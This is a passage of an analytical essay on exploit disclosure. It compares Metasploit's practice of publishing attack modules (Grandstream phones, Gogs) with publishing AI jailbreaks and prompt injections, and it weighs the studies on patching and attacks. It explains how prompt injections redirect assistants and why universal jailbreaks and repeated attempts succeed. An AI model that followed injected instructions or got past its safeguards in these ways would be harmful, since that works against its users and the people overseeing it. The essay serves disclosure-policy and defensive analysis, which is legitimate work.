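# Publishing working exploits with AI vulnerability reports: what Metasploit's practice suggests for jailbreaks and prompt injections

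## What does Metasploit publish with an advisory, and what would the AI counterpart be?

Metasploit is a free, open-source collection of ready-made attacks on computer systems, together with the software that runs them. Security staff use it to break into their own networks, or into a client's with permission, to learn which weaknesses an intruder could use. Anyone else can download it. The American security company Rapid7 owns the project. When Rapid7's researchers find a flaw in a product, they may publish attack code on the same day as the public notice warning about it.

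People who find flaws in AI systems face a similar choice. They can publish the attack in full, describe it in general terms, or give it only to the developer. The attack is usually text, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a question it should refuse, or a sentence hidden in a web page that makes an AI assistant act against its user. Whether Metasploit is a good guide depends on what its maintainers publish, when they publish it, and how much of it has an equivalent when the attack is a prompt.

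### One flaw, from private report to public module

Rapid7's *Glossary* defines a vulnerability as a security hole in software or hardware, which can be as simple as a weak password. It defines an exploit as a program that takes advantage of a particular vulnerability to give an attacker access. The other terms are easiest to learn from an example, such as a recent case involving desk telephones.

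Grandstream's GXP1600 series consists of six internet telephones that run the same firmware (built-in software). Stephen Fewer, a researcher at Rapid7, found that a stranger on the network could take complete control of any of them without a password. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-2329* (2026) explains that the phones answer certain network requests from anyone, and that the code handling these requests copies text into a 64-byte space in memory without checking that it fits. Longer text spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can build a request that uses the spill to run their own commands. The attacker can then read the phone's stored passwords and, on some telephone networks, route calls through another machine and listen in. Rapid7 rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

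Rapid7 first wrote to Grandstream on 6 January 2026 and tried again on 20 January, when the company replied. On 22 January Rapid7 sent a technical description and working exploit code over a secure channel. Grandstream reported on 2 February that patched firmware, version 1.0.7.81, was available. Rapid7's researchers reverse-engineered the new firmware and confirmed that it fixed the vulnerability. On 11 February they told Grandstream that they would publish in a week, and they published on 18 February.

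In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of silence in between is called an embargo. The *CVD Guide* from CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated such reports since 1988, describes the process as the finder repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Governments now back the practice. In July 2026 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, joined the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts in issuing *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which advises suppliers to publish a policy on how researchers should report flaws to them.

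On 18 February, Rapid7 published an advisory, a public notice that describes a flaw, the products affected and the remedy. In it, Rapid7 explained the faulty code, told owners to upgrade and gave the dates above. It also linked to an exploit module, which is attack code packaged for Metasploit, and to a companion module that collects passwords from a phone after the break-in. MITRE's *Grandstream GXP1600 VoIP Phones* (2026), the flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number, lists the exploit code alongside the advisory and the vendor's release notes. Administrators and attackers who look up the number therefore find both the patch and the attack.

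On that day the code was still a public proposal in Metasploit's development queue. A listing of the finished module is dated 24 February, and Rapid7 announced it in *Metasploit Wrap-Up 02/27/2026* (2026). *GrandStream GXP1600 Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution*, by the module's author, sfewer-r7 (2026), dates the release of the patched firmware to 30 January, three days before Grandstream told Rapid7 about it. Phone owners therefore had 19 days to install the patch before the code was public, and 25 days before the module was finished.

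### What a module contains

Many researchers stop at a proof of concept, a piece of code that shows a flaw is real, perhaps on one machine running one version. H. D. Moore, who founded Metasploit, complained in *Metasploit and Money* (2010) that public exploits came with memory addresses that worked on only one system, with obsolete components, and without the information a tester would need to adapt them. He called them "useless in a professional environment". A Metasploit module is meant to fix these problems. According to Metasploit's guide for exploit writers, they should consider how others will use the code: which versions it works on, whether it crashes the target, and whether a tester with a tight schedule can rely on it without reading the source.

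The module's target list names the systems or versions it can attack. Under Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines*, contributors should list only targets on which they have tried the exploit. The module also has options, such as the network address to attack, and the guidelines recommend sensible defaults so that users have little to set. In the Grandstream module, the only target is "Automatic", because the code detects the phone's firmware version.

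A Metasploit module should also have a check, a function that reports whether a target has the flaw before anyone runs the exploit. Metasploit's documentation for module writers lists six possible results. "Appears" means that the evidence is passive, such as a version number older than the patch. "Vulnerable" is stronger, and can involve an attack, because a writer may use it only if the check took advantage of the bug and got hard evidence, such as the output of a command run on the target. The other four results cover targets that seem safe, services that are present but whose state is unclear, failed connections, and modules with no check. Fewer's check for the Grandstream phones is passive. It reads the model and firmware version, and returns "Appears" for any version below 1.0.7.81.

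Metasploit's current rules for contributors favour a setting that runs the check automatically before the exploit. Unless the user overrides it, the framework stops if the target looks safe, if the check could not get enough information, or if the module has no check. It goes ahead if the check found the service but could not determine whether the flaw is there. Some modules also have a "defanged" mode, which blocks an especially damaging action until the user switches the protection off. The contributor must explain the damage (the rules' example is an exploit that permanently changes a system's main password). Contributors must also supply test results, including a successful run against a laboratory machine. Rapid7 has also used the checks without the exploits. Its *Vulnerability Scanning with the Metasploit Remote Check Service Beta Release* (2021) announced a product in which the company's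 scanner requests only safe checks from Metasploit and cannot deliver an attack.

Metasploit's documentation defines seven reliability ranks, and each exploit has one. "Excellent" is for exploits that never crash the target. The next three ranks depend mostly on how well the module selects the right version to attack. The bottom three are close to success rates: 50% or more on common platforms for "Average", under 50% for "Low", and 15% or less for "Manual", which also covers modules that are useless until someone configures them. The phone module's author, sfewer-r7, gave it the second-highest rank, "Great". In his notes on side effects, he reports that the phone's web service crashes and restarts, that the attack works repeatedly, and that it leaves traces in the logs.

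The last part matters most for the comparison with AI. An exploit gets the attacker in, and a payload then runs. Metasploit's *How Payloads Work* explains that payloads are stored in their own directory, sorted by platform, and that the framework combines them with an exploit when the user runs it. The same payload can work with hundreds of exploits. An exploit may also have many possible payloads, ranging from a single command to Meterpreter, the remote-control program that the Grandstream module uses by default. Because exploits and payloads are separate, people who write exploits don't need to write their own payloads, but they also have little say over what others will do with their exploits.

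### The quarrel over full disclosure

Moore released version 1.0 of Metasploit in October 2003, with 11 exploits. In an interview for Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), he recalled that many people thought the tool was unsafe and, in many cases, that nobody should be legally allowed to use it.

The argument behind this was about full disclosure, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw, including working code, whether or not the vendor agrees. Moore, who took part in the dispute, says on The Decibel Podcast that opponents wanted people who found flaws to follow set rules, which "very much included not sharing exploits", and that he refused. He argued that keeping exploits private would give vendors all the power and their customers none, and that only wide publication would make vendors take security seriously. His opponents could reply that publishing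 exploits also helps attackers, and that customers may have no fix to install.

Rapid7 bought the project in October 2009 for an undisclosed sum, according to Leffall (2009) in *Rapid7 Acquires Open Source Metasploit Security Project*. In *Metasploit Rising*, Moore (2009) promised contributors faster releases with the help of the company's staff. Rapid7's present policy combines elements of both sides of the old dispute. The vendor is notified first and given time to respond, but the exploit can still be published.

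### Why Rapid7 publishes the code

Rapid7's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* gives equal access as the company's main reason for publishing exploits. Rapid7 argues that criminals already have attack tools, and that if the same tools are open to everyone, defenders can see which flaws are serious, build ways to detect attacks, and test whether their protections work.

Working code also proves that a flaw can be exploited. A vendor may play a flaw down to protect its reputation, and customers have no easy way to choose between the vendor's account and the researcher's. A module that gains access to the device settles the question. Grandstream had this proof privately four weeks before publication, so releasing the module gave new proof only to the phones' owners and other researchers.

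An owner can also use the module to test a patch. Running the exploit against an updated machine shows whether the patch works, while a version check only shows which version is reported. Vendors sometimes believe they have fixed a flaw when they have not, and Rapid7's policy has a special rule for that. There are also ways to test a patch without running an exploit. For example, Rapid7 reported confirming Grandstream's patch by taking the firmware apart.

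One argument for publishing exploits is that defenders can run them in a laboratory, see what traces they leave and write rules to detect them. In May 2026 Rapid7 published an advisory and a module for a flaw in Gogs, a program that organisations install on their own servers to store source code. Rapid7's *Authenticated RCE via Argument Injection in Gogs (NOT FIXED)* (2026) lists the error message that an attack leaves in the server's log and the recognisable name of an access token that the module creates. It also warns that a cleverer exploit might be less obvious, so rules that catch people using the module could miss other attackers. Metasploit's guide for exploit writers encourages them to make their traffic harder to detect, which lets defenders test their rules against a harder case but also gives attackers a better tool.

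Rapid7 also claimed, in a 2013 post inviting outside researchers to turn their discoveries into modules, that public modules have "a nearly magical effect" on how fast patches and other protections arrive. It gave no figures. The company has a commercial stake in all of these arguments because it sells a professional edition of Metasploit and scanners that look for known flaws. Its customers had a check for the Gogs flaw in an update dated one day after the advisory.

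### When Rapid7 publishes it

Metasploit's acceptance guidelines describe "a fixed 90-day window" between first contact with the vendor and release of the exploit, but Rapid7's disclosure policy sets a default of about 60 days. The policy almost certainly governs, because the guidelines present the 90 days as a summary of "the Rapid7 policy" and not as a separate rule. The guidelines apparently were not updated after Rapid7 rewrote its policy at the end of 2022, when it explained that its old "one size fits all" approach no longer suited the variety of flaws its staff were finding. Rapid7 also released the Gogs module 72 days after telling Gogs's maintainers about the flaw, when no patch existed, which a fixed 90-day rule would have forbidden.

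By default, Rapid7 tells the vendor in confidence, informs CERT/CC after 15 days, and after 60 days publishes enough detail to demonstrate the flaw. A vendor who is visibly working on a fix can get 30 more days. If the patch comes out early, Rapid7 aims to publish within 24 hours of learning about it, although with Grandstream it took 16 days from the vendor's message, some of which were spent arranging a CVE number. CERT/CC's own limit is 45 days, which it already considers tough for a large organisation, and it sees no benefit in a shorter one. Rapid7's policy sets no separate deadline for modules. In both the Grandstream and Gogs cases, the code came out with the advisory.

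The exceptions to the default are as follows.

| Situation | What Rapid7 does |
|---|---|
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Publishes about 72 hours after discovery, with or without a patch |
| The vendor's patch does not work | Publishes at once, or up to 45 days after telling CERT/CC |
| Nobody maintains the product, or the maintainer does not respond | Publishes 45 days after telling CERT/CC, or on a date the two agree |
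| The flaw is in a hosted service that only its operator can fix | Considers whether publication is of any value if the operator fixes it within 60 days; may publish if not |
| The flaw endangers life or health, as in medical equipment | Waits 30 days after the patch comes out, and allows up to 180 days for a patch |
| The flaw is trivial, or affects a single installation | May never publish |

When two exceptions conflict, the shorter time applies. Rapid7 deliberately waits after a patch is out only when there is danger to life, so that owners have time to install it.

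These rules apply to Rapid7's staff. Outside contributors decide for themselves when to go public. Under Metasploit's guidelines, they may submit modules for undisclosed, unpatched flaws, and Rapid7 offers to help if they would rather coordinate disclosure.

Even so, much of what enters Metasploit concerns flaws that are already known. The contributor rules advise beginners to start with an exploit from ExploitDB, a public archive of attack code, and rewrite it as a module. In such cases a way to exploit the flaw is also public already, and the module adds convenience and reliability. The maintainers occasionally hurry, usually for high-profile flaws such as those that attackers are already using or that the American cybersecurity agency has announced. They may then take over an unfinished module from its contributor to complete it sooner.

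Once a patch exists, a published exploit endangers only the owners who have not installed it, whereas an exploit published earlier endangers every owner and leaves them without a fix. In the Gogs case, the flaw let anyone with an ordinary user account take over the server, and the default configuration let anyone create an account. Rapid7 counted 1,141 Gogs servers visible on the internet and assumed that many more sat behind company firewalls. It reported the flaw on 17 March 2026, and the maintainer acknowledged the report on 28 March, then ignored three further messages. On 28 May Rapid7 published the advisory and the module, with advice to close public registration and restrict who could create new projects. The next day, its staff wrote the missing patch themselves. The maintainer released it on 7 June, according to Rapid7's *Burgess warned* (2026), an updated text of the advisory. For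 ten days, anyone could have a working attack, while owners of Gogs servers could change settings but had no fixed version to install. The quick release is weak evidence that publication forced the maintainer to act, because he also had a finished patch that he had not had before.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws. The release note that announced the Grandstream module also announced one for Ollama, a program for running language models locally. The flaw it exploits lets an attacker write files to the computer and then take it over. This flaw has a 2024 CVE number and fits Metasploit's format without changes. The hard cases are those where the software runs as written but the model does something it should not.

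A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The safeguards may be the model's own training to refuse, or a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model that checks requests and answers and stops the harmful ones. The attacker is the person typing, and the model does what that person asks. The harm comes later, when the attacker uses the output, such as a weapon recipe or malicious software, against other people.

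In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. When the user asks for something innocent, such as a summary of the morning's mail, the system also follows the hidden instructions. The victim is the user, whose messages, files and accounts the system can access.

A prompt injection is therefore much closer than a jailbreak to the Grandstream flaw. The phone's owner was the likely victim, wanted to know about the danger, and could install firmware or unplug the phone. The user of an AI assistant can likewise disconnect it from a mailbox. A jailbreak's eventual victims have nothing to install or disconnect, and they may never have heard of the model. The defenders who could run a published jailbreak as a test, if there are any, are the vendor and the companies that build products on its model.

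### What the parts of a module would be in a prompt

In the table, an artifact is the working prompt, script or dataset that reproduces an AI flaw.

| Part of a module | Grandstream phones | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target list | Six models, firmware below 1.0.7.81 | The assistant, its model version, and the tools and data it can reach | The model version and the classifiers around it |
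| Options | The phone's network address | The place where the hidden text sits | The request to insert, the number of attempts |
| Check | Reads the model and firmware version | Plants a harmless instruction and watches whether the system obeys | Tries a request that the safeguards should block but whose answer is harmless |
| Rank | "Great" | Share of attempts in which the system obeys | Share of attempts, across many requests, that get a usable answer |
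| Exploit | An overlong request to the phone | Wording and placement that make the system treat outside text as a command | Wording that gets past the safeguards |
| Payload | A remote-control program | The planted command | The harmful request |

Most of the rows carry over, with some loss. The target list works best for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, because a given set of files stays the same. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can change a classifier overnight without changing the model's name. A jailbreak that worked one day may therefore fail the next, with no version number recording the change. For the same reason, the gentler check, which reads a label and returns "Appears", is often not available. A tester has to try the attack, which in Metasploit's terms is the more aggressive check that can return "Vulnerable".

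Metasploit's ranks would have to be read differently for AI attacks. The lower ranks already allow for exploits that usually fail, and AI attacks often fail because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But a failed attack on a server may crash it and alert its owner, while a failed prompt normally takes only a few seconds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.15, the ceiling of Metasploit's lowest rank, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 96%. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a vendor that watches for repeated attacks may close the account well before the twentieth. Still, a success rate that would make a software exploit nearly useless can be enough for a jailbreak, so an artifact's documentation would have to give both the success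 rate per attempt and the number of attempts the vendor tolerates.

The largest difference is in the payload, which in a prompt injection is an instruction in plain language. Much like a Metasploit attack, a prompt injection has two parts. The first gets the system to follow text from a stranger, and the second is the instruction it follows. A tester can keep the first part and replace the instruction with a harmless one, such as including an agreed nonsense word in a summary. If the word appears, the tester has confirmed the flaw without anyone losing data. Some Metasploit checks similarly run a harmless command and read the output. A harmless payload makes the test safe for the person running it, but it does much less to make publication safe, because a reader can keep the first part and write a different instruction. Metasploit users need a payload that suits the target's processor and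 operating system, though the framework supplies one.

A universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, is an exploit without a payload. The attacker supplies the payload, which can be any request. A researcher who publishes the prompt therefore gives attackers everything they need, even if the demonstration uses only a mild question. A Metasploit exploit could ship with a payload that only prints a message, but a universal jailbreak has no dangerous component to remove, and any restriction added to the prompt would be a line of text that the reader could delete. The harm depends on what the model knows and can do once its safeguards are bypassed, so the same prompt may be much more serious on a strong model than on a weak one.

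A narrow jailbreak is less of a problem in this respect. If the wording works for only one question, the exploit can't be separated from the payload, and publishing it gives away one answer, which may be harmful enough, depending on the question. Jailbreaks can fall anywhere between narrow and broad, and a finder who has tried a prompt on three topics doesn't know how broadly it works. Somebody has to test that before anyone can say what publishing the prompt would release.

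Metasploit's own rules would also exclude many AI findings, regardless of how dangerous they are. Metasploit asks for attacks on widely deployed software and rejects attacks on a service that exists in only one place. Its guidelines give the example of an exploit that exposes private Facebook profiles, which is excluded because Facebook has "exactly one deployed instance". A jailbreak of a hosted model is similar, because only the vendor can fix it, one fix reaches every user, and no administrator needs a module to check whether a local copy is up to date. Under its policy for hosted services, Rapid7 likewise sees little value in most disclosures after such a fix. It makes an exception where customers could use the details to search their logs for signs of past attacks. That exception applies to prompt injection, where a business may want to know whether its assistant has followed an attacker's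 instructions. It hardly applies to a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, where the attacker was the customer and the vendor holds the logs.

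## Does publishing exploit code speed up patching?

Rapid7 claimed that public modules bring patches sooner, but it did not distinguish between the vendor who writes a patch and the owner who installs it. A vendor may hurry to avoid angering customers, while an owner weighs the risk of a break-in against the trouble of updating a working machine. Attackers also react to published code, so installing a patch a few days sooner helps owners little if attacks start earlier by more than that.

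Some researchers have studied the announcement of a flaw, and others the release of working code, which may come before or after the patch. Both sides of the dispute tend to apply evidence about one of these situations to another.

### How vendors respond to disclosure

The best-known estimate of how disclosure affects vendors' patching comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The paper combines records from CERT/CC, which keeps reports confidential for up to 45 days, with records from SecurityFocus, a website whose mailing list carried flaws as researchers posted them. Some vendors therefore had time to work in private, while others learned of a flaw when the public did. The paper estimates that once a flaw is public, the chance that a vendor who has not yet released a patch will do so at a given moment rises nearly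 two and a half times.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, put the increase at about the same level, 137%, and estimated that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched faster when a flaw was severe, and more slowly when CERT/CC had not handled it. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC's contacts and technical analysis may explain the second difference, in which case a good private channel also speeds up patches.

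These estimates are for disclosure of the flaw, with or without working code. They also depend heavily on how the analyst adjusts for differences between flaws. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the team's published data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors patched publicly disclosed flaws more slowly than privately reported ones. The blogger suspected that finders tend to report the worst flaws privately and that vendors fix the worst flaws first. After fitting a model that included severity, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer, in line with the published study.

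That conclusion appears to be backwards. The post uses a Cox model, a standard method for analysing how long something takes to happen, in which a positive coefficient means that the event, here the patch, comes sooner. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source products are positive, which matches the finding by Arora's team that vendors patch these faster. The average coefficient for private reporting is also positive, which implies that vendors patch privately reported flaws sooner. For a flaw of average severity, the printed coefficients imply faster patching with private reporting in 2001 and 2002, but with public disclosure in 2003. The model fits poorly, and a rough blog exercise does not overturn the published estimate, but a result that changes direction from one year to the next is a reason for caution.

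The comparison is harder because finders choose when to publish. Some may publish because they have lost patience with a slow vendor, which makes publicity seem to delay patches. Publicity can also seem to speed up patching, because other finders may wait until the patch is nearly ready.

Vendors also work differently now. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) examined 473 flaws that entered the CVE catalogue in 2019 and that attackers later exploited. For over 80% of them, the vendor had released a patch by the time the catalogue entry appeared. Publicity cannot speed up a patch that already exists, so if disclosure still hurries vendors, it must do so mostly in advance, because they know a deadline is coming. No study seems to have measured whether vendors patch faster when they expect working code to be published along with a description.

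### How quickly owners install the patch

The main evidence on owners is Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021). Kenna, which sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned the report and supplied the data. The Cyentia Institute, a data-analysis firm, analysed it. The sample covers almost 60,000 flaws catalogued from 2017 to 2020, with scan records for 13 million machines and other assets at nearly 500 organisations.

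Cyentia compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose patch came out first. The averages in the table come from Cyentia's report. The shares of systems patched and the delays in detection signatures (patterns that let security software recognise an attack) come from SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*.

| Measure | Exploit code first | Patch first |
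|---|---|---|
| Systems patched within 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Systems patched within 6 months | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| Systems patched within 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Average time to fix, over the first year | 63 days | 53 days |
| Time until owners had fixed half of systems | 112 days | 97 days |
| Median delay before a detection signature | 27 days | 4 days |

Early exploit code did not make owners patch faster. Kenna concluded that it harms defenders, but the patching figures are too close to show much harm, and the ten-day gap may be partly due to how Cyentia counted. It counted from the day a flaw entered the CVE catalogue, so if the patch came later, the total included days when owners had nothing to install. The 2020 edition offers some evidence against this explanation. It found that security teams took longer to fix flaws with early exploits even after the patch was out, according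 to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

Kenna also applied the result to vendors, dismissing the argument that early exploit code promotes "quicker patch release". But the report's figures show when owners installed patches, not when vendors released them.

A more serious limit is that both columns contain only flaws with public exploit code. The comparison shows what happens when code comes out early instead of late, but not whether owners install a patch faster when an exploit exists than when none does. That second question is the one that matters for a module like the one for Grandstream's telephones, which was published after the patched firmware.

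Patching speed depends far more on the product than on whether exploit code is public. In Kenna's data, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their Google and Microsoft flaws, and about 900 days to fix half of their Linux and SAP flaws. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern on 8.4 million Windows computers, tracking patches for 1,593 flaws in ten common programs. The typical flaw took 45 days to disappear from half of the computers that had it. Programs that updated themselves were patched faster, and security analysts' computers reached the halfway point in 18 days. A new Metasploit module may well hurry people who follow security news, as analysts do, but they are a small minority of computer owners.

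Nappa and colleagues also measured what share of computers had the patch when an exploit appeared, and the median was at most 14%. On these figures, most owners would still be exposed if Rapid7 met its 24-hour target, unless the product updates itself.

### How attackers respond to published code

Published exploit code is linked much more strongly to attacks than to patching. Cyentia found public exploit code for 6.5% of the flaws in Kenna's sample and signs of real attacks on 3.7%; 1.3% had both. So about 20% of the flaws with public code had recorded attacks, compared with under 3% of the rest. About two-thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code.

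Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity, across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the patch, attacks ran an average of 98 days ahead of attacks on flaws where the patch came first. Cyentia's figure compares these two groups of flaws, although Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* described it as a 98-day advantage over defenders. The gap between the groups also grows over time, so a longer study gives a larger number. The 2020 edition, which covered a shorter period, put the gap at 47 days.

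Publishing an exploit before the patch also reveals the flaw early, so the 98 days may reflect early disclosure as much as the code itself. Cyentia also measured this shift from the patch date, so a slow vendor would make attacks look early even if the attackers had done nothing differently. The attacks can also come first, with researchers writing public code after studying them.

### Attractive flaws attract everyone

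The fifteenfold difference has a similar weakness. People who write exploits for publication look for flaws that are serious, practical to attack and present in widely used software. Attackers look for the same things, so both groups would choose some of the same flaws even if neither influenced the other.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on each flaw in a popular product and 10 on each flaw in an obscure one, regardless of whether public code exists. Suppose also that half of the flaws with public code are in popular products, but only one in forty of the others are. The flaws with code would then average 505 attempts and the others about 35, a ratio of more than 14 to 1, even though the code had no effect. Real researchers may not favor popular products this strongly when they publish code, but Kenna's comparison doesn't control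 for popularity, so we can't tell from it how large the effect is.

*The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, gives reasons to take selection seriously. Using records of attacks on more than a million computers, it found that mass attackers prefer easy-to-use, high-impact flaws and are slow to add new ones. For over two years after attacking a computer through one flaw, attackers were more likely to return with the same flaw than with a new one. The paper attributes this to the work needed to build a new attack. That also supports the case against publication, because free working code removes some of the work.

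As a partial control, Cyentia looked only at flaws that let an attacker run commands on the target remotely, because some flaws need no special code to exploit. The gap grew to nearly 30 times. The restriction makes the flaws more alike in what they allow, but not in how many machines have them, so it weakens the selection argument but doesn't rule it out.

Cyentia also considered whether publishing code only makes attacks easier to see, because security companies can use it to write signatures. If so, early code should bring early signatures. Instead, signatures came later, and less than 0.2% of recorded attack activity fell on the first day that a signature was in use. This evidence is good on the timing of attacks but weaker on their volume, because security sensors may recognise a famous public exploit more reliably than a private one, and Kenna's definition of exploitation could include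 authorised tests and researchers' scans. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) counts only attacks that the owner did not authorise, and calls exploit code and exploitation "only loosely linked".

The best check on Kenna's numbers is *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), which compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. That makes it hard to believe that code alone multiplies the volume by fifteen. Attacks came earlier in both studies, and that effect is probably real. Most of Kenna's difference in volume is more likely due to selection, and perhaps some of it to better detection.

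Earlier attacks are harmful even if the total stays the same, because fewer owners have installed the patch when they arrive.

### Metasploit on its own

Nearly all of these figures combine Metasploit modules with other public code, which ranges from half-working demonstrations to finished tools. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which describes a system for predicting which flaws attackers will use, counted 24,133 flaws with published exploit code, of which only 1,905 had a Metasploit module. In 2022, Metasploit added 94 entries, compared with 1,591 on GitHub, where anyone can post code. An earlier version of the system, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), separated ready-to-use exploits from demonstrations but grouped Metasploit with two commercial toolkits.

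*Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) examines Metasploit alone. It uses four years of records from honeypots, decoy machines that log attacks, at about 50 sites in 30 countries. The researchers ran Metasploit's exploits against a copy of the honeypots in a laboratory, recorded the traffic, and searched the logs for similar traffic. They found about 19,000 matching groups, many of which probably had nothing to do with Metasploit, since different tools can leave the same traces. They kept about 700 groups that were unusually active around the release of the matching Metasploit module.

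In these groups, attacks peaked one day after release and faded within another day or two. The researchers had expected a slower rise as amateurs heard about each new exploit. They concluded that the users were a few organised people who watched for new modules and immediately tried them across the internet. Some attacks came shortly before the release, so attackers did not always get the exploit from its publication.

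Part of this result comes from the method. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier discarded any group whose busiest day fell more than five days from the release, so the remaining groups had to peak near it. That rule does not explain why the peak came the next day or why it ended so quickly. But there were few attacks, and decoy records can't show whether an attack came from a criminal or a curious researcher.

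The study is also nearly twenty years old and did not cover patching. No study appears to have tested whether a Metasploit module makes vendors release patches sooner or owners install them sooner. The evidence on attackers is this one imperfect result, which suggests that at least some of them use new modules immediately.

### When a patch is enough to build the exploit

Attackers do not need a published exploit if they can work one out from the patch. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed and infer the flaw. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that when a vendor patched a flaw that had not been public, attacks on it spiked and then gradually declined.

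Writing an exploit used to take skill and time. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 11,079 exploits from ExploitDB that it could match to a CVE number. On average, they were published 37 days after the patch, though 14% were published before it. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found that the time from a flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue to its first exploit on GitHub has clearly shortened over the years. Both studies use publication dates, so attackers who keep their code private may have had it sooner.

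AI models have made it much easier to identify a vulnerability from its fix. In July 2026, Louis Nyffenegger, the founder of a security training company, wrote that finding the relevant change in a public code repository takes minutes and that a model can explain it in seconds (PentesterLab, 2026). Maintainers used to hide security fixes among unrelated edits, which worked because people tire of reading code. Nyffenegger doubts that this tactic still works against a model.

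Nyffenegger gives two cases. Researchers mentioned a serious flaw in Fastjson, a programming library, and other people had working exploits before the researchers released the full details. Much the same happened with a flaw in the website software WordPress. Nyffenegger does not say which tools these people used, and two cases can't show how often this happens. But they show that a vague announcement can now be enough to start people looking for a flaw, even when the finder holds back the code.

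Publishing an exploit after a patch does less harm when attackers can quickly build their own. If attackers need *a* days after the patch to build an exploit, and a public module appears after *m* days, the module saves them *a* − *m* days, or none if *m* is larger. The Grandstream code became public 19 days after the patched firmware. That saved 18 days for an attacker who would have needed 37, Unit 42's average for public exploits, and no time for one who could rebuild the exploit in two days.

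Defenders also gain from a module only the time they would have spent building one, whether they are a company testing its patch or a security firm writing a signature. If a model can build the exploit in an afternoon, the module saves them only that afternoon. Owners have also treated a public exploit as a warning that a flaw is urgent, but it is a weaker warning if attackers can produce an exploit for almost any patch they choose.

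Neither the harm nor the benefit falls to zero. A tested Metasploit module still helps users who could not tell whether a model's code was wrong. Comparing versions is also harder when the vendor does not publish its source code, as with the firmware in most devices. The argument also applies only when there is a patch to study. When a finder publishes an exploit before the patch, as Rapid7 did with the flaw in Gogs, attackers may get something they could not easily have built, so the danger of publishing falls less.

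Delaying an exploit's release after the patch also achieves less than it used to. Kenna recommended a longer delay, and praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, for giving owners 30 extra days before it publishes full details. That delay protects owners only from attackers who cannot work out the details themselves, while automatic updates also protect them from attackers who can.

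*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* looks at software flaws during Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. By 28 October 2026, about 2% to 5% of the flaws had public exploit code, depending on the group of firms. Exploits have become easier to build, but this has evidently not led people to publish one for every flaw. A larger share of exploits may be private as a result.

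### Did the norm make patching faster?

Supporters of publication can also make the broader argument that vendors patch quickly because they know somebody will publish if they don't. These studies cannot test that, because if all vendors expect publication, they will hurry to patch every flaw, and comparing flaws will not reveal the effect. Most vendors now have a patch ready by the time a flaw is public, which is consistent with this argument. But vendors have also built security teams and regular update schedules over the same period, which could also explain this. Even if the threat of publication did speed up patching, a deadline for publishing a description of the flaw, without an exploit, might have been enough.

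Disclosing vulnerabilities probably made vendors release patches sooner in the early 2000s. Rapid7 may be right that its Metasploit modules also speed up patches, but there is no comparable evidence for publishing working exploits. When exploits came out early, system owners did not install patches faster, and attackers probably struck sooner.

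## How does a vendor fix a jailbreak or a prompt injection?

Users of ordinary software can take months to install a patch, and a published exploit works against them until they do. When the flaw is in a hosted AI model, only the vendor has to act. How long a published jailbreak stays dangerous then depends on how quickly the vendor can fix the flaw and how complete the fix is.

Retraining a model is slow and expensive, but it is generally not the vendor's only way to patch a jailbreak. Arguments about publishing jailbreaks often assume that it is. If that were true, nearly every published jailbreak would resemble Rapid7's Gogs module, an attack that came out when users had no fix. A vendor can also close accounts, add filters or instructions, train a new safeguard classifier, or take the model offline. For many prompt injections, it can change the software around the model. Most of these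 repairs, however, block a known technique and leave the underlying weakness in place.

### Closing accounts

A vendor can close a person's account within minutes of noticing that they are extracting dangerous answers, but it has to monitor use of the model to notice. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring (checks that run outside the live conversation) among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026.

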